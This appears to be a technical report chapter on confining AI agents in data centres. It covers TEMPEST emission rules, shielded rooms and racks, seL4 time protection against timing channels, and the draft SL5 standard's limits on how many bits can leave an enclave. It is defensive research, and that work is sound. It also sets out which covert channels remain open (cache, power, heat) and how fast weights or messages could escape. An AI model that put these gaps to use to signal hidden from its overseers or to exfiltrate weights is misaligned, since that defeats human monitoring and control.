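Walls can make up for a lack of distance. Signals from a room 20 metres from the fence lose 26 dB from distance alone, and if the room's metal walls take off another 14 dB, it counts as being 100 metres away. BSI warns that only metal is of much use.

The same arithmetic explains a Dutch rule for voting machines. In 2006 campaigners showed they could eavesdrop on the country's most common model from several tens of metres, and the government then required equipment that met "Zone 1–12 dB". Zone 1 equipment should be safe from a listener at 20 metres. Reducing emissions by another 12 dB cuts their power by a factor of 16 and the safe distance by a factor of four, to 5 metres.

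Many unmodified commercial devices already meet the limits for Zone 3. Level A devices, at the other extreme, emit very little through either the air or their cables. A signal that gets onto a power line, water pipe or air duct can travel much further than through the air, so an agency has to control all such infrastructure in its area. If the agency shares its building with others, BSI's *Division of buildings and properties into zones* requires either Level A devices or a shielded enclosure with filters on every line leaving the enclosure.

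### Red and black equipment

Inside a secure building, the rules separate red equipment, which processes unencrypted classified information, from black equipment, which handles only unclassified or encrypted information. The danger is that a signal from a red machine gets onto a black telephone line or power cable, which carries it out of the building.

*Red/Black Installation Guidance* (1995), issued by NSTISSC, the US committee then responsible for securing national security systems, sets distances to prevent this. A red processor that meets Level I should be 50 centimetres from black equipment, black power lines and any black wire that leaves the controlled area. For noisier processors, the distance is usually one metre. Red and black cables should be at least 5 centimetres apart, or 15 if they run side by side for more than 30 metres. Optical fibres can share a duct under certain conditions.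 Wireless systems should be prohibited in all cases.

The guidance relaxes as the controlled area grows. NSTISSC calls this area the inspectable space, meaning the space around the equipment in which spying is impractical or the owner has the legal authority to find and remove a listening device. If it extends more than 100 metres, a red processor no longer needs to be separated from black equipment in general, only from wires that leave the space or connect to a radio transmitter. A signal that jumps to a black machine deep inside the site has no such wire to carry it out.

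The mains supply is similarly exempt from filtering if the building's transformer is inside the inspectable space and supplies an average load of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes (roughly 100 kilowatts). Large AI data centres use thousands of times as much, so under this guidance most could leave their supply unfiltered if the transformer stood on their own land.

A specially trained government employee, the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, studies each site and decides which of these measures, if any, it needs. This saves money, since an air base's operations room can have thousands of cables leading out of it, and Anderson wrote that filtering them all and keeping red and black apart can cost millions.

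### Shielded rooms

The strictest public requirements for a room come from NSA's *National Security Agency Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), known as NSA 94-106. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, the required attenuation reaches 100 dB at 10 gigahertz, so one ten-billionth of the signal's power gets through. The NSA also asks for at least 100 dB of isolation on the power supply, from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

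To check the enclosure, testers put a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other. They measure around doors, air ducts, filters and joints, and at least once for every 180 square feet of surface, including the floor and ceiling. The lowest attenuation they find counts as the whole enclosure's attenuation, so one bad door seal can make a room fail. The tests start at 1 kilohertz, so they don't cover the slowly changing magnetic fields that passed through metal in the air-gap experiments.

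Most rooms for classified intelligence work fall well short of this. In the United States, these rooms are called Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), and their design follows Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), first published in 2010. Where a room needs radio shielding, the accompanying technical specifications show foil between layers of plasterboard, extending 6 to 8 inches along the floor and ceiling. According to In Compliance Magazine, this foil layer cannot match the performance specified in NSA 94-106, which requires a metal enclosure on all six sides with special doors and filters.

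The TEMPEST authority can ask for other measures besides foil. A presentation by the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024) lists power filters, radio-proof doors, separate red and black networks, and dielectric breaks, which are non-conducting sections that stop pipes or ducts from carrying a signal through the wall.

Requirements are getting stricter, at least for buildings. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence required all SCIFs in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association (2026). A 2023 order makes countermeasures against radio leaks mandatory in all new Navy SCIFs, according to a list of current rules from NAVFAC (2024), the US Navy's construction command. Elsewhere, the requirements still depend on location. The US military's checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026),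 requires inspectors to consider TEMPEST at every overseas site but only at some domestic ones.

### What is still secret

The public documents explain how the system works but leave out most of the numbers. NATO and the US government have not published the full emission limits for each level. BSI classifies part of the basis for its tests and reveals it only to manufacturers with security clearance and a legitimate interest. New Zealand publishes its general rules, but *Emanation Security Threat Assessments* (2025), from its signals intelligence agency, GCSB, lists the test standard and the threat assessment guide as confidential. Anderson recalls that technical details of zoning appeared briefly in 2007 and were then withdrawn, perhaps because the Americans objected.

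An AI company can therefore copy the distances and the shielding but cannot look up how strong a signal a certified machine may give off. Without that figure, it cannot use Shannon's formula to work out how much information might still get through. It would have to buy certified equipment and measure the remaining signal itself.

### The 2026 memorandum and the request for an inquiry

In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, summarised the public record for Senator Ron Wyden in *Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026). The summary describes four measures that the US government has used since the Second World War.

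Distance keeps sensors hundreds of feet away, so that signals fade before anyone can pick them up. Shielding blocks the signals with metal around the device or the room. Masking runs many devices at once, like the ten teletypewriters of 1951, so that a listener has trouble isolating one. Filtering, in the memorandum, means adding something to an emission or removing something from it so that it travels less well. Bell Labs had used the word more narrowly, for removing signals from power and signal lines.

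Jaikaran and Benson think that cloud computing provides some of this protection as a side benefit, because data centres run many machines at once and are physically distant and hardened. Van Eck's experiments are a reason for caution about relying on the number of machines. He found that a room full of terminals did not hide any one of them, because each radiated most strongly at its own frequencies, even when two were the same model. Thousands of servers may mask one another better than his 1980s terminals did, but this would need to be confirmed by measurement.

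Jaikaran and Benson's main finding in the memorandum is that they could not identify any uniform policy on TEMPEST across the federal government. A 1981 policy made the head of each agency responsible for managing the risk, but it is unclear how far agencies applied it. The Departments of Defense and Energy both mention TEMPEST in their rules, but Jaikaran and Benson could not tell whether either checks compliance. FIPS 140-2, a prominent civilian federal standard for encryption devices issued in 2001, discussed TEMPEST attacks, but its 2019 successor, FIPS 140-3, does not mention them.

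This reflects what is public more than what the government does, because Jaikaran and Benson worked from unclassified and declassified documents and note that much of the subject remains secret. The military's June 2026 checklist cites a 2004 national policy on compromising emanations, "as amended", so there may well be a common policy that outsiders cannot read.

In March 2026, Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown sent the memorandum to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress (Wyden and Brown, 2026). They asked it to investigate how large the threat is, how well the government's defences work, what more the government could tell the public, and whether makers of phones and computers could build in protection at a reasonable cost. GAO's last review of the subject, *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986), found the countermeasures very costly but did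 not assess how well they worked. GAO appears not to have replied or issued a report so far.

Many experts would be surprised if GAO found a widespread threat. In Jacobs's *Lawmakers launch probe into hidden "eavesdropping" risks in modern computers*, Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls such attacks real but exceedingly difficult, and doubts that every activist needs a SCIF. According to Jaikaran and Benson, attackers rarely need to collect stray signals because ordinary hacking works so well. A spy agency might still prefer stray signals because passive listening leaves no trace.

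A few successful TEMPEST attacks are public. Anderson describes how British scientists noticed in 1960 that encrypted messages from the French embassy in London carried a faint second signal, which turned out to be the plain text. Since governments have good reason to hide their successes and losses, the short list of known cases is weak evidence that there were few. The list is even weaker evidence about AI agents, because a foreign spy who finds TEMPEST attacks too difficult can hack the network instead, while two agents whose network messages are all logged don't have that easier option.

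### An outsider beyond a boundary

Official US definitions describe compromising emanations as unintentional signals. The standards limit how much of them reaches an outsider beyond a boundary, such as a fence or the wall of a shielded room. Two AI servers in the same hall are both inside that boundary, and any signaling between their agents would be deliberate.

For radio signals, distance alone makes a large difference. Suppose that a server stands 100 metres from the fence and one metre from its neighbour. If the signal has a ten-thousandth of the noise's power at the fence, a channel 1,000 hertz wide could carry only about 0.14 bits per second there, a leak slow enough for almost anyone to accept. At the neighbouring server, the signal is 40 dB stronger, so with the same noise the channel could carry 1,000 bits per second. There is probably more noise in a data hall than at a fence, and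 an ordinary server has no antenna or radio receiver to pick up the signal. But the site could pass its TEMPEST assessment whether or not the neighbour can receive the signal, because the inspector is concerned with what reaches the fence.

A program that signals on purpose can give off stronger signals than it would by accident. The US government apparently treats intentional signals as a separate subject. Anderson found that declassified documents use another code word, Teapot, for the study and control of intentional emanations, which they define as those "hostilely induced or provoked". He reports little else about it.

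TEMPEST testing takes some account of malicious software. Anderson describes tests in which engineers feed artificial signals into a device to imitate an attacker who has taken it over, then check whether those signals can be detected outside. An operator of AI agents would want to know something similar. But he also understood that normal certification doesn't account for how much a receiver gains from knowing what to look for, so a certified device might still be able to send a message slowly to someone who listens for long enough.

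Inspection is the part of TEMPEST least suited to this case. The officer in Japan was looking for an antenna that did not belong there, but in a data hall the receiver would be another server that the operator itself had bought, installed and switched on.

### Zones, shielded racks and the machines inside

Some of these rules do separate machines from one another, so they might still help an operator who draws the boundaries in different places.

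A zone that covers a whole building does not reduce signals between the machines inside it, because they are all within the same boundary. Level A devices do better because their limits assume a listener one metre away, or behind a thin wall, and neighbouring racks are about one metre apart. Using these devices would reduce radio signals between two servers as well as signals to the outside. It would not reduce signals carried by heat, and because the limits are secret, the operator could not calculate how much of a deliberate signal would remain.

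Red and black separation also helps only partly. NSTISSC recommends distances between red equipment and black equipment or outgoing lines, but not between red processors, and red machines can share a power supply. An operator could treat one group of agents as red and another as black, which would give them separate power and cables and put 50 centimetres or a metre between them. In the air-gap experiments, 50 centimetres would have stopped the heat channel, but even a metre would not have stopped the slowest magnetic signals or the fastest radio channel, both of which need a special sensor to receive them.

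Shielded racks are a much stronger remedy, and they are already on the market. *Notification of Intent* (2022), from the NCI Agency, which buys NATO's communications equipment, lists certified racks and cabinets as a separate category. If each rack has its own metal enclosure, each is outside the other's boundary, much as BSI's rule for shared buildings treats the department next door as an outsider. A radio signal between the racks then has to get through two walls. Two enclosures that each met the highest attenuation figure in NSA 94-106 would weaken it by 200 dB, a factor of 10²⁰. Cabinets may not perform that well, and doors and joints leak more than flat metal, but even half that attenuation would leave very little signal for a receiver to detect.

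The racks still share electricity and cooling. NSTISSC warns that a filter always leaves a conducting path for the frequencies it passes, and a power filter has to pass the mains current. Slow changes in the current a rack draws would therefore still reach the building's wiring. The NSA found an early form of this effect in the 1950s, when the voltage on a cipher machine's power line varied with the number of rotors moving. A separate uninterruptible power supply for each rack would help against faster signals, because it converts the incoming current and generates a fresh supply, but it would still draw more power from the building when the rack is busy.

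Heat is also harder to contain than radio. Heat was one reason the Signal Corps rejected Bell's shielded mixer, and a rack of AI servers gives off far more than any wartime cipher machine. The cooling air or water has to pass through the enclosure, and its temperature changes with the workload. Separate cooling for each rack would probably reduce this channel to almost nothing, but it would cost more.

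A shielded rack also doesn't isolate the servers inside it from one another. They share a power supply and the same air, and no TEMPEST rule requires a barrier between them. To address this, an operator would have to enclose each server separately or avoid the need for isolation by reserving each rack for agents that are allowed to communicate freely. The second option is much cheaper, but even its cost is hard to estimate from published prices because Anderson's factor of five refers to PCs, and in an AI server the chips account for much more of the total cost than the case does.

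TEMPEST measures also do not record what passes between machines. An operator with a certified enclosure around every rack could reasonably believe that little radio signal passes between racks, but would not be monitoring any that does. Monitoring it would require separate sensors in the hall, which would be prone to the false alarms that Guri describes.

The most useful rule for an AI operator may be BSI's requirement that a computer be approved as a fixed combination of parts. BSI records every component and cable and tests each machine before use, and adding even a network card voids the approval. The rule is meant to keep emissions low, but it would also expose a radio or magnetic sensor added to a server, which most of the faster air-gap channels need as a receiver.

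## Removing timing channels by design: the seL4 kernel

Two agents on the same processor can affect each other through delays rather than radio waves, so metal enclosures don't prevent this. An operating system could in principle prevent these delays, whereas fuzzy time only blurred them. Probably the most thorough attempt uses seL4, the small kernel on which Alhindi builds separate compartments for AI agents.

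### Lipner's virtual time

In a 1973 note, Lampson sought to control what a confined program does to the rest of the system. *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply, proposed dealing with timing channels by controlling what a program can learn about time instead. Each program would get a virtual time that depends only on its own activity, as Crowell, Ng and colleagues explain in *The Confinement Problem* (2013). If a calculation takes a thousand steps, the program's clock advances by the same amount whether its neighbours are busy or idle, so the program can't tell that anyone delayed it.

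Lipner saw two difficulties. Programs share resources on almost every system, and users have a sense of time that the computer does not control, so someone with a wristwatch can still notice that an answer came late. According to Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, he concluded that a system could close Lampson's storage and legitimate channels with little loss of performance, but that closing the covert ones seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". He thought closing them might be impossible where programs share physical resources.

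Part of that penalty is idle hardware. According to a recollection on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, any resource that a system allocates on demand is a channel. To hide one program's demand for the processor from another, the scheduler would have to assign time slots in advance and leave unused ones empty.

Saltzer (1975) pointed out in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* that one of the rules Lipner endorsed could itself open a storage channel, the supposedly easier kind to deal with. The rule gives every new file the classification of the most secret thing its creator has read, so the classification can reveal what a program has been reading.

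### Time protection

*Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) describes an operating system that lets programs keep an accurate clock but tries to ensure that nothing one domain does can change how fast another runs. A domain is a program or group of programs that the security rules treat as a unit. For AI, it might be one agent and the code it runs. Time protection is named by analogy with memory protection, which stops programs from reading each other's memory.

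The team built time protection into an experimental version of seL4. The kernel divides any hardware that domains use at the same time and clears any hardware they take turns using.

It can divide the larger caches because the physical address of a piece of data determines which section of the cache may hold it. Engineers call these sections colours. If the kernel gives each domain memory of different colours, their data never compete for the same space. The number of colours is

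colours = S / (wP)

S is the size of the cache, w is the number of places in it where any one piece of data can go, and P is the size of a page, the unit in which the kernel hands out memory. One cache in the team's Intel chip holds 256 kilobytes and has w = 8. With 4-kilobyte pages, that gives 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours, so at most eight domains can each have their own part of that cache. The chip's largest cache has 32 colours. An operator with hundreds of agents would not have enough colours in either cache to give each agent its own.

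The small caches inside each core have too few colours to divide between domains, as do the branch predictors, which guess a program's next instruction from its recent history. The kernel therefore clears all of these whenever it switches a core to another domain.

Clearing a cache takes longer if it holds changed data, because the processor first has to copy that data back to memory. The outgoing domain could use this to signal through the length of the switch, so the kernel always waits until the slowest possible switch would have finished. On the Intel chip, the team set the switch time to about 59 microseconds.

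Domains also share the kernel. In one test, two programs had separate parts of the caches but used the same copy of the kernel, and one could still send the other 395 bits per second through the traces that kernel calls leave in the cache. The team therefore gives each domain its own copy. The copies have to share about 9.5 kilobytes of data per core, such as the list of programs waiting to run. The kernel reads all of this data at every switch, which is meant to leave the same traces each time. Making a copy took 79 microseconds on the Intel chip, less than a third of the time Linux needed to start a program.

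Finally, the kernel assigns interrupts, the signals devices send to make a processor pause and respond, to particular domains, so a device that belongs to one domain can't interrupt another domain. Before this change, one program could send another about 0.9 bits per turn through interrupts, and afterwards the team detected no communication through them.

### Leakage and speed

For each component, the team ran a sending program and a receiving program and estimated how many bits each symbol conveyed to the receiver on average. Noise makes this estimate slightly positive even if there is no channel. To find how large an estimate chance could produce, they shuffled their data 100 times to break any link between what was sent and what the receiver measured. They counted a result as a leak if it exceeded both the 95% limit for chance and one thousandth of a bit, the finest difference their tool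 could resolve.

The table shows the results for the Intel chip, a Core i7-4770, in thousandths of a bit per symbol.

| Component | Without protection | With time protection | Limit for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cache in the core | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Instruction cache in the core | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Table of recent memory addresses | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Predictor of branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
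| Predictor of branch directions | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

Only the second-level cache still leaked. Ge and colleagues traced most of this to the prefetcher, which uses a record of past accesses to predict what data a program will need next and load it early. The kernel had no practical way to clear that record. Turning the prefetcher off reduced the leak from 50.5 to 6.4 thousandths of a bit per symbol, still slightly more than chance would explain. If each symbol took 2 milliseconds, as in the test of the shared kernel, the leak with the prefetcher on would amount to about 25 bits per second, well above the Orange Book's acceptable limit of 1 bit per second.

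The team found no remaining leak on an older Arm chip, but some of those tests were weak. One of the chip's branch predictors leaked only 7.5 thousandths of a bit without protection. With protection, any result up to 73.5 thousandths could have been due to chance, so the test could not have detected a leak of the original size. On newer Arm chips, the team had earlier found fast channels that no available instruction could close.

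These figures are not upper limits, because all the tests used fairly simple signalling methods, meant to show whether a channel existed rather than to make it fast.

Time protection slowed programs surprisingly little, given Lipner's forecast. The team ran a set of scientific programs with half the cache, the extra work at each switch and the fixed waits. The programs ran 3.4% slower on average on the Intel chip and 1.1% slower on the Arm chip, with worst cases of 11% and 7%. Clearing every cache completely at each switch would also have closed the Intel leak, but it takes 271 microseconds instead of 30. If domains take 10-millisecond turns, clearing everything uses about 3% of the processor's time instead of 0.3%.

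These figures don't include a potentially larger loss of processing capacity from idle cores. The processor's cores share buses, which the kernel can't divide or clear. To confine a program designed to leak information, Ge and colleagues therefore had to assume that only one domain runs at a time on the whole processor. An agent that needs only one core would leave all the others idle during its turn.

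For public clouds, they dropped that rule and stopped trying to prevent covert channels, since customers' virtual machines can contact the outside world anyway. An operator who wants to log everything its agents exchange needs the stricter version.

### What a proof would state

A test can't show that no channel exists, so the seL4 researchers want a proof. They already had one for storage channels. It shows a property close to Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference, in which changing one domain's secret changes nothing that another domain can read. The proof covers everything in memory that the kernel manages, but not how long operations take.

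Heiser and colleagues argued in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) that a proof covering timing might not need an exact model of the processor, which manufacturers don't publish and which would be too complex to reason about anyway. If the system divides or clears all shared hardware, a question about timing becomes a question about what is stored where, which is the kind that the seL4 proofs can handle.

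Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, turned this idea into mathematics. Their model has three kinds of hardware state: parts that the kernel can clear, parts that it can divide, and the clock. They don't try to predict the order in which a program uses memory. They only keep a list of every address it might touch, deliberately made too long, and let the hardware do anything at all with those addresses. If TA is the set of addresses that the system may touch while domain d is running, and P(d) is the memory that belongs to d, the main condition is

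TA ⊆ P(d)

So everything in TA must also be in P(d). A running domain may then leave secrets in its own part of the cache, which no other domain can observe, or in the core, where the kernel erases them before the next domain starts. The time the switch takes may vary, but the wait at the end hides the variation.

Buckley and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that these measures prevent timing leaks if a kernel meets the condition, handles every switch correctly and satisfies the older definition of confidentiality. They did not prove that seL4 meets all three requirements.

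They also assumed that the hardware behaves as they modeled it, for instance that the time needed to clear a core depends only on what is in that core.

The attempt at a proof uncovered a flaw that measurements had missed. Ge and colleagues made the kernel read its shared data at every switch to put the cache into a fixed state. Buckley and colleagues realised that ordinary reads can't guarantee this without exact knowledge of how the processor chooses which data to evict, which manufacturers rarely reveal. They later found that nearly all of this data could be kept unshared, and that the kernel uses the rest in the same order every time.

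### How far the work has got

Trustworthy Systems, the research group at UNSW Sydney that developed time protection, had a three-year grant, starting in 2019, to verify it (Trustworthy Systems, *Time Protection*). The proof was still unfinished in September 2026.

Sison (2026) explained part of the delay in *Where are we with Time Protection?*. The existing seL4 proofs run to more than a million lines, and many assume that some kernel step changes nothing. Adding each address the kernel touches to a list counts as a change, and it broke so many proofs that more than 685 still needed repair after the team had fixed others. The team had not yet reached the kernel's actual code.

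The new plan is to fix each domain's list of addresses in advance and show that nothing in the kernel ever points outside it. This work was in progress for the kernel's abstract description. For the C code, Liang had demonstrated a method on a small part and argued that it would extend to the rest (*Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, 2025).

People who install seL4 don't necessarily get time protection. In April 2024 Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's inventors, wrote on the project's mailing list that time protection was still experimental and not in the main version of the kernel.

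The planned proof also starts with domains that are not allowed to communicate at all. Agents that work as a team need some permitted links, and even a one-way link can leak information backwards. If one domain writes to shared memory and another reads it, the reader changes what is in the cache, and the writer can detect that. Sison reports that copying each message into separate memory stops this leak but adds 19–34% overhead per page. Reserving cache colours for shared memory wastes space because typical Arm boards have only 16 colours, and trying to tidy the cache with ordinary reads still leaked information.

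A proof of this kind is less useful for a two-way link. The older seL4 proofs treat permission to communicate as all or nothing, so if one agent may send to another, it may convey anything in that direction, including through the timing of its messages. To keep a complete log, an operator would have to route every message through a trusted program that sits between the two agents and forwards messages at fixed times.

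### An instruction that resets the core

Time protection works only to the extent that the hardware lets the kernel clear the parts it can't divide. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the Intel and Arm chips the group studied had no way to clear many parts of the core, and that some of those parts couldn't be switched off either.

The researchers got around this with RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may extend. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) proposed a "temporal fence", an instruction that makes the timing of everything after it independent of what happened before. The operating system could choose which parts of the core the instruction cleared.

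Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues built three versions of the instruction into CVA6, an open-source processor core, in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022). According to Buckley and colleagues, the instruction resets everything programs don't officially rely on, then waits until a set time has passed. It closed every known timing channel on that processor. The added circuits increased the silicon area by 0.4%, and a reset took no longer than clearing the data cache alone.

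Buckley's team ran its modified seL4 on this core. With a shared kernel, a receiver obtained 9.6 thousandths of a bit per symbol. With separate copies of the kernel, it obtained 0.1 thousandths of a bit, equal to the limit of what chance could produce.

CVA6 is a simple core that executes instructions in order. Fast processors reorder instructions and keep far more hidden state, so it was unclear whether the idea would work on them. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) adapted it to the OpenC910, a larger core that reorders instructions, and reported full protection with a 1.0% loss of performance.

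The group's newest test platform, Cheshire, adds a last-level cache that the kernel can split into parts of different sizes and clear one at a time. This should reduce the overhead of permitted links. The missing features therefore seem practical to build, but ordinary Intel and Arm servers don't have them.

Someone also has to check that a chip does what the proof assumes. *Granite* (2026) presents a way to prove that a detailed processor design leaks no more through timing than a written contract permits. Its example contract, from cryptography, permits programs to leak which memory addresses they use. That is enough for careful encryption software, which keeps secrets out of its addresses, but another program could choose its addresses to send a signal. A proof for time protection would instead need a contract about dividing and clearing hardware.

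### What the model leaves out

The formal work so far assumes a single core that runs one program at a time. With several cores, domains running at the same time compete for buses and for the path to memory. An Intel feature limits each core's memory traffic, but Ge and colleagues judged its limits too approximate to stop covert channels. The model also leaves out memory controllers, through which two GPUs in one server can exchange data.

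None of this work covers GPUs. A GPU has its own caches, counters and schedulers, which seL4 can't clear unless the manufacturer provides a way to. The counters that linked separate partitions on Nvidia's GH200 show that a vendor can divide most of a chip and miss one part.

Buckley and colleagues also exclude temperature, power draw, sound and radio, arguing that these channels generally require physical access or at least proximity. That makes sense against a remote attacker, but agents on the same server are already close enough. Resetting a core doesn't cool it, so an agent's code may be able to tell that the previous domain worked hard if it can read a temperature sensor or if the processor slows down when hot.

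### Taking the clock away

Deterministic execution is closer to what Lipner had in mind. A deterministic system makes a program's results depend only on its inputs and gives the program a virtual clock that counts the program's own progress. Ge and colleagues mention Determinator, a 2010 system of this type for clouds, and a later extension that performs input and output on a schedule.

The approach has one big advantage over time protection. The program can't measure any delay, so it doesn't matter which component causes it. The bus and the memory controller stop being a problem, even though nobody has divided or cleared them.

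Removing every clock is difficult. If messages from outside arrive as soon as they are ready, a program can tell time by comparing their arrival with its own progress, so input has to follow a schedule. Ge and colleagues consider it infeasible to deny attackers access to real time except in extremely constrained settings. An agent that browses the web or reads the dates on new files operates in a far less constrained setting.

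StopWatch, from 2013, runs three copies of a system and releases each result at the median of the three times. If a neighbour delays one copy, the median still lies between the times of the other two, so the neighbour has limited influence unless it also shares hardware with them. Ge and colleagues describe StopWatch as effective but very slow. It also needs three times the computing, which few companies would accept for a large AI model.

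### Why AI workloads raise the cost

The programs in the 2019 speed tests used about 220 megabytes of memory each, a tiny fraction of what a large AI model needs. Time protection also prevents agents in different domains from sharing one copy of a model. Domains may not share even read-only memory, because attackers have used shared program code to spy on other users. Ten agents in separate domains, each with its own 500-gigabyte model, would need 5 terabytes for the weights alone.

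The operator could instead put the model in its own domain and have the agents send it requests. But each agent's wait for an answer would then depend on how heavily the others use the model, which creates a new timing channel. To close it, the operator would have to reserve a fixed slot for each agent and hold every answer until the slot ends. Waiting for the worst case takes microseconds when a processor switches domains. With a language model, the longest answer can take minutes more than a typical one, so most of each slot would be wasted. Agents also spend much of their time waiting for tools, and their slots would stay empty while they wait.

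Deterministic execution has the same problem with requests to a shared model, since each answer must arrive at a point that doesn't depend on other agents. It would also force the many parallel parts of a GPU to combine their results in a fixed order, even when some finish early.

Time protection looks more practical for the code that agents write and run than for the models themselves. That code usually runs on ordinary processors and needs much less memory, and most of the channels between programs on a shared chip require an agent to run its own code. On current Intel and Arm chips, small leaks like the one through the second-level cache would probably remain, and all the cores of a processor would have to run code for only one agent at a time.

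## Draft security standards for AI data centres

Shielded racks and time protection help only if operators use them, and ordinary data-centre standards give operators little reason to. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared widely used standards, including NIST's control catalogue and ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of a data centre that trains advanced AI models. It found that current standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against emanations, except in classified environments.

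It also says operators probably could not inspect everything their chips exchange. Conventional security relies on devices at the edge of a network that examine what enters and leaves. In a training cluster, enormous amounts of data flow between chips inside the building, over links with no points where a device could inspect the traffic. Monitoring methods from office networks may not be feasible at the speeds of these links.

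The Foundation recommended adding AI-specific requirements to an existing catalogue instead of writing a new one. A draft standard that appeared a month later does this.

### The SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes additions to NIST's catalogue for companies whose models the most capable states might try to steal. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest of five levels that the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, defined in 2024. The attacker considered at this level is an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years to work and up to $1 billion. Current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's introduction to the group behind the draft.

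The draft is version 0.1, from March 2026, and no company has to follow it. It focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, so that companies could be ready by 2028 or 2029.

Under the draft, a company's most sensitive work runs on an air-gapped network. The network may span several sites, joined by links that pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The air-gapped network contains smaller networks called Weight Enclaves, for machines that need direct access to a protected model's weights, for instance to train or run the model. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no two enclaves may have a direct network connection.

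Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. This rule should block most of the channels between programs on one chip, because those channels require a program written for the purpose. A model in an enclave can still write code, but the code for its experiments runs outside the enclave, in confined physical or virtual machines on the wider network.

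Hidden communication between agents is a bigger risk on that wider network because agents' code can run there without a full human review, and virtual machines on one server may share caches and memory controllers. Thiergart and colleagues want the code to have limited privileges, but they don't require a separate server for each agent or any protection against timing channels. Their draft has no entry for SC-31, NIST's control on covert channels, but the draft covers only part of the planned standard, so a later version could add one. In guidance on that control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Maximum Bandwidth*, NIST warns that eliminating covert channels completely is usually impossible without a significant loss of performance.

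### Rooms, racks and encrypted links

All equipment on the network must be in Red Zones, rooms that meet parts of ICD 705, the US rules for classified rooms. Their walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Metal shielding and power conditioning, in line with TEMPEST/1-92, keep signals from leaving the zone but don't stop them from passing between machines inside it.

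The ban on wireless devices is more useful for isolating agents. Every connection must be wired, and Thiergart and colleagues also prohibit video-conferencing equipment, cameras and microphones, which rules out most of the receivers used in the air-gap experiments. Nobody may be in a Red Zone alone, which makes it harder to plant a sensor. The zones must have motion detectors, but agents don't need access to their readings.

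In the enclaves, systems that process protected models also need shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106 or an equivalent, which the draft describes as 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Thiergart and colleagues justify the racks partly by the risk from spies and partly on the grounds that advanced AI models "could potentially modulate EM emissions for covert communication". This is the only place where they discuss a model signalling through its hardware. The racks are optional on the wider network, where agents' own code runs.

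The draft also requires the accelerators in an enclave (GPUs and other chips that do most of the calculation for AI models) to encrypt everything they send one another over links such as NVLink. Anyone who taps the cable then gets unreadable data. Before sending anything, the accelerators must verify each other's identity without relying on the server's main processor.

Two programs could still communicate by competing for the link, as in *NVBleed*. Encryption can also hinder the operator, because a recording of traffic on the cable is of little use unless somebody can decrypt it.

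Current accelerators don't meet all these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the isolation of the accelerator's memory depends on protected software on the main processor. New security features take years to develop, so companies have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

Thiergart and colleagues also describe what they call composition attacks, in which an attacker leaks data by combining several operations that are each authorised. Checking signatures doesn't prevent this. They suggest that built-in software on the accelerator could accept operations only in an approved order, or that the company could merge operations into larger units and verify that no combination of these units leaks data. It is uncertain whether either approach would work for training and running large models.

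### A limit on what leaves the enclave

Thiergart and colleagues assume that some of these defences may fail, so they want hardware at the boundary of each enclave that limits how many bits per second can leave. The limit holds even if an intruder controls every computer in the enclave and nobody detects the attack.

This protects model weights because they are so large. If S is the size of the weights in bytes and R is the limit in bits per second, the shortest time in which they can leave is

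t = 8S / R

The draft doesn't set a value for R. If R were 1 megabit per second, a terabyte of weights (8 × 10¹² bits) would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to steal. If the enclave's ordinary output used 90% of that limit and the thief wanted to avoid disturbing it, the theft would take about two and a half years.

An operator can also use the formula to choose a limit for R. Leaking a terabyte would take at least a year if R were no more than about 250 kilobits per second. S should be the size of the smallest copy a thief would find useful, since weights stored with half as many bits per number take half as long to send. The operator also has to count all enclaves that hold the same model. If ten of them each leaked a different tenth, the time would fall from 93 days to nine.

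A large collection of data allows a higher limit, as with Gligor's satellite images. The limit of 1 megabit per second is 10,000 times the rate that the Orange Book called high.

But a message of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of plain text, crosses the same boundary in a millisecond. The table covers other limits. Its last column gives the number of copies of a model that could send out text at the same time if each wrote 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, at four characters per token and 8 bits per character. Compressing the text would allow more copies.

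| Outbound limit | One terabyte of weights | A 1,000-bit message | Copies of the model that can write at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 0.01 milliseconds | about 31,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 1 millisecond | about 310 |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 0.1 seconds | 3 |
| 100 bits per second | 2,500 years | 10 seconds | none |

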